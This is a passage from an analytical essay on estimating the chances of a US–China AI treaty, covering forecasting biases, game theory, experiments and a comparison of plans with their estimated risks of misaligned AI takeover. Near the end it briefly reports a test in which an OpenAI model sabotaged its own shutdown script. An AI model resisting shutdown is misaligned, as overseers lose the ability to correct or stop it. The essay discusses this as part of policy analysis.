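Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Someone who predicts every year that the United States and China will not sign a strict AI treaty will have a perfect record until the two countries sign one, so a good record of predicting no change is not evidence that a forecaster can tell when change will come.

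The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to prefer a crowd to one expert. People's accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with their views on long-term risks, so we can't settle a disagreement about the long term by asking who did better in the short term.

### Why long shots can stay overpriced

Bettors on horse races have long tended to overpay for bets on horses that are unlikely to win. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias. Prediction markets can also overprice unlikely outcomes, even when many traders know the price is wrong, because traders would earn little by correcting it.

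Suppose a strict treaty has a 1 percent chance of being signed within three years, but a contract that pays a dollar if it is signed costs 5 cents. A trader who bets against the treaty pays 95 cents and gets back 99 cents on average. That is a return of 4.2 percent over three years, or about 1.4 percent a year. Anyone who can get a better rate from a savings account has no reason to make the bet, so the price can stay at five times the true probability.

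The possible gain is even smaller at real prices. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which had an end date of December 31, 2027, a bet against a valuation between $2.25 trillion and $2.5 trillion cost 99.7 cents and could gain 0.3 cents.

Logarithmic scoring on forecasting sites can also push low estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 2 percent instead of 1 percent loses almost nothing if it does not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives forecasters who are unsure of a small probability a reason to report the high end of their range. A published 5 percent for a treaty may therefore be too high. But it would be a mistake to lower every small estimate for this reason, because superforecasters gave 2.3 percent to something that AI did three years later.

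### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

The most worrying error may be in the reasoning that produced the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that we actually want, we also have to consider the case where it isn't. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound,

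P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst argues that a treaty has a 1 percent chance of success. We think the argument is 80 percent likely to be sound, and that the treaty would have a 15 percent chance if it is not. The estimate is then

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.038

or 3.8 percent, nearly four times the analyst's number. Almost four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong. Even if the argument had shown that success was impossible, the estimate would be 3 percent.

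Ord and colleagues developed the method for catastrophic risks, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A report might put the risk at one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand given a flaw, the corrected estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. The doubts in the treaty example would lower an estimated 40 percent chance of success to 35 percent. The correction also lowers very high estimates, so an analyst who is 99 percent sure that a treaty will succeed should be less sure.

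Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be sound by dividing it into theory, model and calculation. For a treaty, the theory might be that governments sign agreements only when they expect to gain from them. The model might be the six links in the chain, with an assumption about how they affect each other. If the theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model has a 90 percent chance given an adequate theory, and the arithmetic has a 99 percent chance of being right, then the argument has about an 80 percent chance of being sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). Even 99 percent may be too high for the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

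A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes a low estimate much more trustworthy. If it also gives 1 percent and is 80 percent likely to be sound, the chance that both arguments are flawed is only 4 percent, and the estimate falls from 3.8 to about 1.6 percent. But arguments about treaties are rarely independent. The historical record and the step-by-step method both give a strict AI treaty a low chance, and both estimates depend largely on the assumption that great powers will keep treating each other as they have in the past.

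The correction is weak because its least certain input has the most influence. Nobody has a good way to choose the 15 percent. If it were 5 percent, the estimate would be 1.8 percent, and if it were 40 percent, 8.8 percent. Someone could use the formula to justify almost any hopeless plan by assuming that the plan would do well if its critics were wrong. It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. The 29 percent estimate from the record of past treaties already included a 50 percent chance that the old cases were irrelevant, so correcting it again for that reason would be a mistake.

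### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment, and that all three fail here. There are no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a similar theory of technological progress and governance. Personal judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups still disagreed after months of trying to persuade each other.

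Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent is not a reason that every reasonable person has to accept. They do not object to forecasting as research or in companies, and they would use forecasts of AI milestones in public policy.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a related point about data. A trend in deaths caused by today's AI would describe today's AI, when people are worried about much more capable systems. The record of past treaties has the same limitation, because governments made them before superintelligence was a serious prospect.

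In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue more broadly that probabilities are useful for repeated events like car accidents, but misleading when people cannot list what might happen. One of their examples is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Barack Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was in the compound, and Obama felt that the numbers hid the uncertainty instead of informing him. Kay and King recommend that decision-makers first ask what is going on, then look for a plan that would still work if their answer is wrong.

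These objections apply to some governance forecasts more than others. Forecasters can use some relevant history to estimate whether the United States and China will sign a treaty by 2030, and everyone will be able to see whether they did. It is much harder to forecast whether the treaty would prevent a catastrophe, because that depends on how dangerous superintelligence would have been without it. A forecast of "success" that combines the two questions is only as reliable as its answer to the harder one.

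### Why refusing a number does not remove it

One reply is that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts in words, which are harder to check. Before the Trump-Xi summit in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) told readers of *AI Safety* to "expect little agreement". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. The summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents. Both forecasts look reasonable, but we cannot tell how surprised Campbell or Lewis and colleagues would have been by a larger deal, or by none.

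In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues for expressing risks as numbers. She notes that 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases like "highly likely" in widely different ways. Numbers also let readers track changes of opinion. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a single case, chosen afterward by someone from Metaculus, so it shows what a good forecast can add but not how often forecasts are good.

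Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", which raises the question of what range. A reader of their essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

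The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that we have to rely on rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had data from thousands of launches to show who was right, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting.

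Narayanan and Kapoor put the heavier burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, while Price puts it on people who would dismiss a possible catastrophe, because that mistake could do the most harm. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. More accurate forecasts would not settle which of these cases an AI treaty more closely resembles.

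A decision can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a foundation declines to spend $1 million on a project that it would value at $50 million if it worked. If the foundation cares only about expected value, it is acting as though the project has less than a 2 percent chance of working. Kay and King could answer that it may have other reasons, such as not understanding the project well enough to supervise it. That is fair, but the foundation can then state those reasons and check whether they are good. Working out the implied probability also shows how precise an estimate the decision needs. If every serious estimate lies between 3 and 10 percent, the foundation does not have to know which one is right, because they are all above 2 percent.

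## When a forecast of failure makes failure more likely

The chance of an AI agreement, unlike the chance of rain, depends partly on what people believe it to be. A government that expects its rival to keep racing has less reason to hold back, and funders and diplomats put less work into a treaty they consider hopeless. If the treaty then fails, the pessimists look right, even if it could have succeeded had they expected it to.

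### The assurance game

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain AI development or race, without seeing what the other decides. Each government scores the four possible results from its own point of view:

| Result for this government | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | R | 10 |
| It races while the other restrains | T | 8 |
| Both race | P | 4 |
| It restrains while the other races | S | 0 |

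This is an assurance game, because each government prefers to restrain if the other does (R is greater than T) and to race if the other does (P is greater than S). If a government believes the other will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth *q*R + (1 − *q*)S to it on average, and racing is worth *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Restraint is the better choice when

q > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

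By restraining, the government loses P − S if the other races and gains R − T if the other restrains too. With these values, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 2), or 67 percent.

If each government sees a 10 percent chance that the other will show restraint, restraint is worth 1 to each of them and racing is worth 4.4. Both race and get 4, when they would have got 10 if both had shown restraint. If each puts the chance at 70 percent, restraint is worth 7 and racing 6.8, so both show restraint. The two cases differ only in the governments' beliefs, not their goals. Each government also has to think about what the other believes. Even if Washington is sure that Beijing would like a deal, it should expect Beijing to race if Beijing thinks Washington will.

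When an agreement's chance of success depends on whether governments expect it to succeed, either of two forecasts can be accurate. Suppose an agreement between two governments has a 5 percent chance of success if their confidence in it is below some threshold, and a 90 percent chance if their confidence is above it. A forecast of 5 percent would be accurate if both governments believed it, and so would a forecast of 90 percent.

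Changing a government's beliefs about its rival cannot help if T exceeds R. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 12, a government does better by racing even when it is certain that the other will restrain itself. The formula gives a threshold of 200 percent, which is impossible to meet. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Only a change in the payoffs can help. If a government that cheated had a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing 6, T would fall from 12 to 9 and the threshold to 80 percent.

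Which game the United States and China are in depends on what their leaders think superintelligence would do. A leader who expects it to bring lasting dominance will prefer building it alone (T) to both sides holding back (R). A leader who thinks it would kill everyone, whoever built it, will see almost no difference between both sides building it (P) and only the other side building it (S), and so needs very little confidence that the other side will hold back before doing the same.

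Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Suppose that a race between two countries would be disastrous but one country racing alone could be careful, so that R is 10, T is 12, S is 4 and P is 0. Each government then holds back only if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is below 67 percent. Telling both that the other will probably hold back would make them race. A forecast of failure can defeat itself too, if it alarms negotiators into making a concession they had been refusing.

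### Experiments with a catastrophe

Economists have tested how people behave when they can avoid a shared disaster only by cooperating. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, everyone in the group lost €15. Before giving anything, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

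If the other nine players each give 15 chips, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 more, but if the others give nothing, no single player can prevent the loss. So the students had a good reason to give if they expected the others to. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss in this version, and all ten did when the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In two further versions, a computerized wheel picked the required number of chips, from 100 to 200, after the students had contributed. Sixteen of the 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four still had at least an 80 percent chance of suffering it. Groups gave too little because each player gained by leaving the expensive chips to others, even though the group would gain if everyone bought them. Between 100 and 200 chips,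 each extra chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the usual €0.05 per chip, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group.

The students' promises also became less reliable. With a fixed threshold and a fixed loss, they pledged 14.7 chips on average and gave 15.1. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged 15.8 and gave 7.7.

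In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty cooperation should survive. If the possible thresholds span 10 chips, each chip cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, worth €1.50 to its buyer, which is more than it costs. If they span 20, a chip is worth only €0.75 in reduced risk. The dividing line is a span of 15.8 chips. The results for 500 students fit this closely:

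| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, and expert opinion varies widely. These results suggest that two governments could agree that a catastrophe is possible, want to avoid it, and still do too little. But students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would act. The game also had ten players and no inspectors or penalties. With two players, each would keep half the benefit of its own restraint instead of a tenth.

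A warning partway through might help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while others knew only that they needed between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups got a warning that narrowed the range. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent gave at least $120, compared with 30 percent of the uncertain groups that got no warning. The share was 40 percent among groups whose warning narrowed the range to $84–$156, and 70 percent among those whose warning narrowed it to $108–$132. With ten groups of each kind, even the increase from 30 to 70 percent could have been chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range gave the $132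 that would have made them completely safe.

### Could they succeed if they tried?

People often call a treaty infeasible when they mean that governments will not attempt it. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) separates the two ideas with the example of a father who is too lazy to get up for his daughter's hockey game. He almost certainly won't go, but nothing prevents him. The paper proposes that an action is feasible for someone if they would have a reasonable probability of success *if they tried*. By this test, going to the game is feasible for the father, but brain surgery is infeasible for someone with no medical training.

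In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith developed this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first is whether a goal is compatible with hard constraints, which nobody can ever breach. The second ranks the goals that pass by how likely people are to achieve them if they try, given soft constraints, such as institutions, that vary with circumstances. A strict AI treaty could therefore be quite feasible but still very unlikely, because people may not try to achieve it.

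One objection to judging feasibility by whether people would succeed if they tried is that a forecaster must also predict whether they will try. Some people cannot bring themselves to. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood imagines a champion swimmer whose phobia of harmless jellyfish stops him from attempting a rescue that he would easily complete. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, adds that the test gives strange results for large groups. If everyone on Earth tried to touch their nose next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed, but a plan that depended on everyone doing so would be absurd.

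Stemplowska suggests asking instead whether any incentive would get people to try and probably succeed. This is a useful question about governments, but Stemplowska allows incentives that nobody could offer, such as immortality. A forecaster should consider only incentives that someone could offer, such as access to chips or relief from tariffs. Southwood also points out that a group may not be a single agent that can try anything. The United States and China might each be able to do their part in a treaty and still be unable to work together.

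Both the chance of success given an attempt and the chance of an attempt matter, so a forecaster should report the chance given a serious attempt as well as the chance all things considered. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both governments seriously try to negotiate a treaty, a 30 percent chance of success if they do, and a 1 percent chance if they don't. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

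or about 7 percent. Someone who hears only "7 percent" may conclude that negotiating is pointless, and someone who hears only "30 percent" may expect a treaty. The two numbers together show that the main obstacle is getting the governments to try. Doubling the chance of an attempt would raise the overall chance to about 13 percent.

The forecaster also has to say what counts as trying, and who has to do it. An American attempt that China ignores is very different from a joint one. The definition of trying should not include success, because then the chance of success given an attempt is bound to be high. Guest's definition of "serious negotiations" largely had this problem. A better definition would list things that outsiders can observe, such as both presidents appointing negotiators and funding work on verification.

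### The temptation to publish a hopeful number

If belief can produce an agreement, people who want one have a reason to exaggerate its chances. In the assurance game, a small exaggeration would achieve nothing, because both governments would still race if their belief rose from 10 to 30 percent. Their belief would have to reach 67 percent, and the forecaster's reputation limits how far one announcement can raise it.

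Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival will show restraint. An advocate always announces that the rival will show restraint when that is true, but also does so in nine out of ten cases when it is false. The announcement is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely if the rival will show restraint as if it will not, so a government that knows the advocate's habits should raise its estimate to just 11 percent. A more careful forecaster also always makes the announcement when it is true, but does so in only one out of 20 cases when it is false. This forecaster's announcement is 20 times as likely if the rival will show restraint, so the government should raise its estimate to 69 percent, and only this forecaster could move it past the threshold.

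Barrett and Dannenberg's students seem to have understood this. When the threshold was uncertain, the best target for the group was 200 chips, but only about a third proposed it. In a questionnaire afterward, students said that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to persuade others to give. Groups that didn't know the threshold still proposed higher targets on average than groups that did, but they gave about half as much.

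A hopeful forecast that people believe can also do harm. If Washington believes it but Beijing doesn't, Washington restrains itself alone and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 4. An honest forecaster who worries about discouraging people can emphasize the chance of success if people make a serious attempt, which gives them a reason to try without misleading them about the odds.

### Does a US–China pact need trust?

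In September 2026, analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries had to overcome their distrust before it was too late. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's agency against money laundering, argued that a workable pact should not depend on trust at all. Wagman thinks the two governments need to agree only about catastrophe. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid increase in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow specified work when those signs appeared. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, but thinks cheating could be detectable and carry serious enough consequences to make compliance the sensible choice.

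Wagman still accepts that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained. Monitoring can reduce how much confidence that is. If a government discovers cheating early and starts racing again, the cheat gains a shorter lead, which lowers T, and the government that kept its word loses less, which raises S. Keeping R at 10 and P at 4, the effect might look like this:

| Monitoring | T | S | Belief needed |
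|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| Slow detection | 7 | 2 | 40% |
| Fast detection | 6 | 3 | 20% |
| Almost immediate detection | 5 | 3.5 | 9% |

With the best monitoring, the same 10 percent belief that produced a race would be just enough for restraint. The governments would have to trust the inspectors and their instruments, but they would need little trust in each other. Monitoring works this way only if a government can catch up quickly after it discovers cheating. If a few months of secret AI research could give the cheater a permanent advantage, T would stay high and S low.

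Agreed warning signs would also give the governments a known line to stay behind, even though the real danger point is uncertain. In the experiments, crossing the fixed threshold automatically cost everyone money. Similarly, when countries know where a natural threshold lies, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett put it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. But a company that crosses a line chosen by diplomats may get a better product, so the governments would have to impose the penalty themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deliberate enforcement for the same reason, and cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

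A promise of restraint is weak evidence on its own in this game, because even a government that plans to race would make one. It gets 8 instead of 4 if its rival restrains. Still, Barrett and Dannenberg's review of earlier experiments found that communication greatly improves coordination in games like this one, even when players could gain by lying. Communication is much less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma. It generally works best face to face in small groups, which slightly favors the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

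The two governments have given each other little reason this autumn to expect restraint. Soon after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work. A government could make that promise whatever it planned to do. Letting the other side's inspectors into a large data center would be much better evidence of its intentions, because a government that meant to cheat would have more to lose by it.

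## Deciding by expected value when success is unlikely

A mining company that pays $3 million to drill for copper worth $100 million will usually find nothing, but it should drill if it has more than a 3 percent chance of finding the copper. If an attempt costs *c* and success would bring a benefit *b*, its expected value at a chance of success *p* is *pb* − *c*, which is positive when

p > c / b

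This is the break-even probability, the chance of success above which an attempt is worth its cost.

The copper stays in the ground unless the company drills, so the company can credit the drilling with its whole chance of success. A law may pass without any particular campaign for it, or fail despite one. A campaigner therefore needs the marginal probability, the amount by which an action changes the chance of success. If a campaign would raise the chance from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub>, it is worth its cost when

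p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> > c / b

Suppose a charity can spend $2 million campaigning for one of two laws, each of which would do $500 million of good. The first has a 5 percent chance of passing, but the outcome depends entirely on a court ruling that the charity can't influence. The second has a 1 percent chance, which the campaign would raise to 2 percent. Campaigning for the first law would therefore achieve nothing, while campaigning for the second would add 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million of expected good, for a net gain of $3 million. The charity would break even if it raised the second law's chance by just 0.4 percentage points.

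A low chance of success is therefore a poor reason to give up on an AI treaty, and a high one would be a poor reason to work on it. Unfortunately, marginal probabilities are even harder to estimate than overall ones. One rough method is to estimate what a whole movement achieves and divide by its size. If 500 people raise a treaty's chance from 4 to 9 percent, each adds 0.01 points on average. The 501st person may add less, because others have already taken the most useful jobs, or much more, if the campaign is close to convincing a government. (Whether chances that small should count in full is a separate dispute.)

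### What each plan would be worth

To choose a target, a campaigner also has to compare what different policies would achieve. The AI Futures Project compared Plan A with its main alternatives in Lifland's "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*. The figures below are as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a column for the Japanese company Timewell.

| Plan | What the United States does | Avoids misaligned takeover | Great future | Chance of happening |
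|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Lets companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

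In a misaligned takeover, AI systems seize control to pursue goals that people did not intend. The two outcome columns give Lifland's own estimates, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the scenario's authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely path.

The outcomes differ mainly because the plans allow different amounts of time for safety work. Getting from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over takes about one year under Plan D and six under Plan A. Lifland estimates that researchers would do 200 person-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

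The team's 42 percent estimate is the chance of a great future *if* someone attempts Plan A. The chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is between 0.03 × 0.42 and 0.15 × 0.42, or about 1 to 6 percent. The first version of Hamamoto's column gave 42 percent as Plan A's chance of success, which Hamamoto later corrected.

A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) puts the chance of Plan A higher, at 5 to 20 percent. But that range is for Plan A "or something like it", which presumably includes looser deals that would not count as Plan A in the supplement.

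### Which plan to push for

Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A (a treaty) raises the overall chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover by 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47 points. Moving it to domestic regulation (C+) instead raises that chance by 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 points. On these figures, a treaty is the better target unless its probability is more than 0.47 / 0.20 = 2.35 times as hard to move. Using the chance of a great future instead gives a similar multiple, about 2.1.

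Nobody has measured how hard either probability is to raise, but domestic regulation does not need China's consent, so the treaty's probability could quite plausibly be 2.35 times as hard to raise. The 2.35 figure also depends on there being a race without a treaty, but a president worried enough to sign a treaty would probably have regulated American companies anyway. If the extra point for Plan A comes from C+ instead, it adds only 0.27 points, and the treaty is the better target only if its probability is less than 1.35 times as hard to raise.

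Domestic regulation could also lead to a treaty. If there is a chance *t* that it does, a point moved from Plan D to C+ is worth

0.20 + 0.27t

With *t* at 30 percent, this is about 0.28 points, and the multiple falls from 2.35 to about 1.7. The AI Futures Project moved in this direction in August 2026, when it suggested that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into international coordination, the reverse of the order in its scenario. According to Hamamoto, it reasoned that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and leaked algorithms. Kokotajlo's recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September were also domestic. He called for more transparency and for leading companies to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to something like 10 percent.

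The authors' disagreements matter more than any of these adjustments. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover, while Greenblatt gives it 55 percent. All the authors give Plan A between 70 and 81 percent, so moving from D to A gains at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimate but at most 26 by Greenblatt's. For Plan C, in which the leading company slows down by itself, Kokotajlo's estimate is about 30 percent and Greenblatt's about 80. The Plan C figures come from a different part of the document, so the comparison with Plan A is rough. Still, Greenblatt seems to consider a careful leading company about as good as a treaty, while Kokotajlo considers it far worse, so which policy to push for depends largely on how hard alignment is.

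Greenblatt is less optimistic about companies that make no effort. On an earlier version of this scale, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and 75 percent with almost no dedicated safety work.

### A managed slowdown or an indefinite halt

Plan S would halt frontier AI development for at least several years, possibly decades. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might even be better than Plan A. Lifland still prefers Plan A, mainly because an international deal may not last. Under Plan A, developers would reach AI at the level of top human experts in about five years, then hold it there while those systems helped with safety research. If the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced much more safety research than a halt. Lifland also thinks, less confidently, that a halt would be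 more likely to collapse because it would lack AI tools for enforcement.

A simple model shows how the choice depends on deal decline. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes ten years under Plan A but thirty under Plan S, because researchers have weaker AI to help them. Suppose also that Plan A has a 2 percent chance each year of a catastrophic misjudgment, and that either plan fails if the deal declines first. With a yearly risk of decline *r*, the chances of success are

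Plan A: (1 − r)<sup>10</sup> × 0.98<sup>10</sup>

Plan S: (1 − r)<sup>30</sup>

At the 9 percent yearly risk implied by Lifland's estimate, Plan A succeeds 32 percent of the time and Plan S 6 percent. The two are equal at a yearly risk *r* of about 1 percent, where (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.98. Lifland similarly thinks the plans would be close in value, and Plan S might be better, if the risk of decline were very low.

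People who prefer Plan S dispute the other inputs. They think Plan A requires regulators to keep making fine judgments about which systems are safe, for years and across dozens of companies, when nobody knows how to write rules that good. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic misjudgment is 10 percent instead of 2, Plan A is better only when the risk of decline is above 5 percent. They also doubt that AI will help much with the hardest parts of alignment. If it doesn't help at all, both plans take thirty years and Plan A only adds danger, however fragile the deal is. They also point out that a collapse would be worse under Plan A, because the race would resume with better AI. Kokotajlo agrees that the interval would be dangerous, because the countries would have built up perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

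Another Plan A author gives some support to the worry about regulators, putting the chance of a great future at 95 percent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent after one that relies on blunt limits on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. On those estimates, more than half of the benefit of slowing down comes from running the slowdown well.

Plan S may also be easier to achieve. "Do not train more powerful AI" is a simple rule, and states have mostly avoided human cloning. But governments would have to give up economic gains that Plan A would let them keep. If Plan S were much easier to achieve, it could be the better target even for someone who thought Plan A would be better once in place.

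### What a failed attempt could cost

Dodge and Hochberg think an attempt at AI arms control would do real damage, beyond the wasted effort considered so far. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Since the United States is ahead, a slowdown that only it observed would give China the lead. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about but lacked the will to punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear agreements. They also argue that cooperation can spread the technology it is meant to control. Some of the materials and trained staff from the American "Atoms for Peace" program, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced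 chips and develop its own AI as quickly as possible instead.

The break-even formula can include this kind of harm. If success would gain *G* and failure would lose *L*, an attempt is worth making, apart from its direct cost, when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L)

If *G* is Lifland's 47-point gain and failure would lose 5 points, the attempt breaks even at a 9.6 percent chance of success. At a 3 percent chance, it is worth making only if failure would lose less than about 1.5 points. At 15 percent, that limit rises to 8.3 points.

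The size of *L* depends on how the attempt fails. Most failed negotiations collapse before anyone has restrained anything, and waste little more than time. A signed treaty that one side evades from the start is much worse. If nine in ten failures lose half a point each and the tenth, an evaded treaty, loses 20 points, the average loss is 2.45 points and the break-even probability is about 5 percent. The evaded treaty accounts for more than four-fifths of that average loss.

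Plan A's designers therefore tried to ensure that cheating would gain a country little. Astral Codex Ten explains that they assume both countries will cheat as much as they can. The designers calculate that a country training AI on the few chips it could hide would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation answers Dodge and Hochberg only once inspectors have found nearly all the other chips. In the scenario, both countries pause new training during the first year, while inspectors are still counting chips, so a country that cheated from the beginning might get some months ahead.

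Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to limit the damage if the deal breaks down. China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where neither country could easily defend its data centers from the other. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its exposed chips to stop its rival from seizing them, and the race would resume with roughly the computing power the two had before. This would lower *L* but wouldn't make agreement more likely. It may make agreement less likely, because few governments would want to put their most valuable machines beside a rival.

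Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal, export controls, has a similar weakness. They cite buyers who have smuggled restricted chips or rented them through cloud services as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. But export controls have to stop the same smuggling without Chinese inspectors or cooperation.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strongest for people who think the main danger is Chinese dominance. It is weaker for people who mainly fear losing control of AI, because a country gains nothing by winning the race with a system it can't control. Dodge and Hochberg mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. The test was contrived and the model is old, but the result fits poorly with their advice to go as fast as possible.

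Attempting Plan A can also do harm by making other plans less likely to work. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the view that the only ethical course for safety-minded companies is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", even if everyone else keeps racing. If no global pause follows, the companies that stopped can no longer use their lead for safety research. Alexander objects to giving up this option for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

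Whether the trade is bad depends on its size. Suppose a leading company stops, and this moves five percentage points of probability from Plan C to Plan D. That lowers the chance of avoiding takeover by 5 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.75 points. To make up for it, the company's example would have to move at least 0.75 / 0.47 = 1.6 points from Plan D to Plan A. That is a lot for one company's example to achieve, but not absurd if the company is famous enough. People who think building such systems is simply wrong would not accept this calculation.

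The other plans also account for more of the chance of avoiding takeover than Plan A's advocates sometimes suggest. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, Plan A contributes about 6.5 percentage points to that chance, and the other four plans together contribute about 28.5. Raising the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan C from 40 to 50 percent would add 1.5 points, as much as making Plan A 3.2 points more likely and Plan D 3.2 points less likely.

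### Three attitudes to long odds

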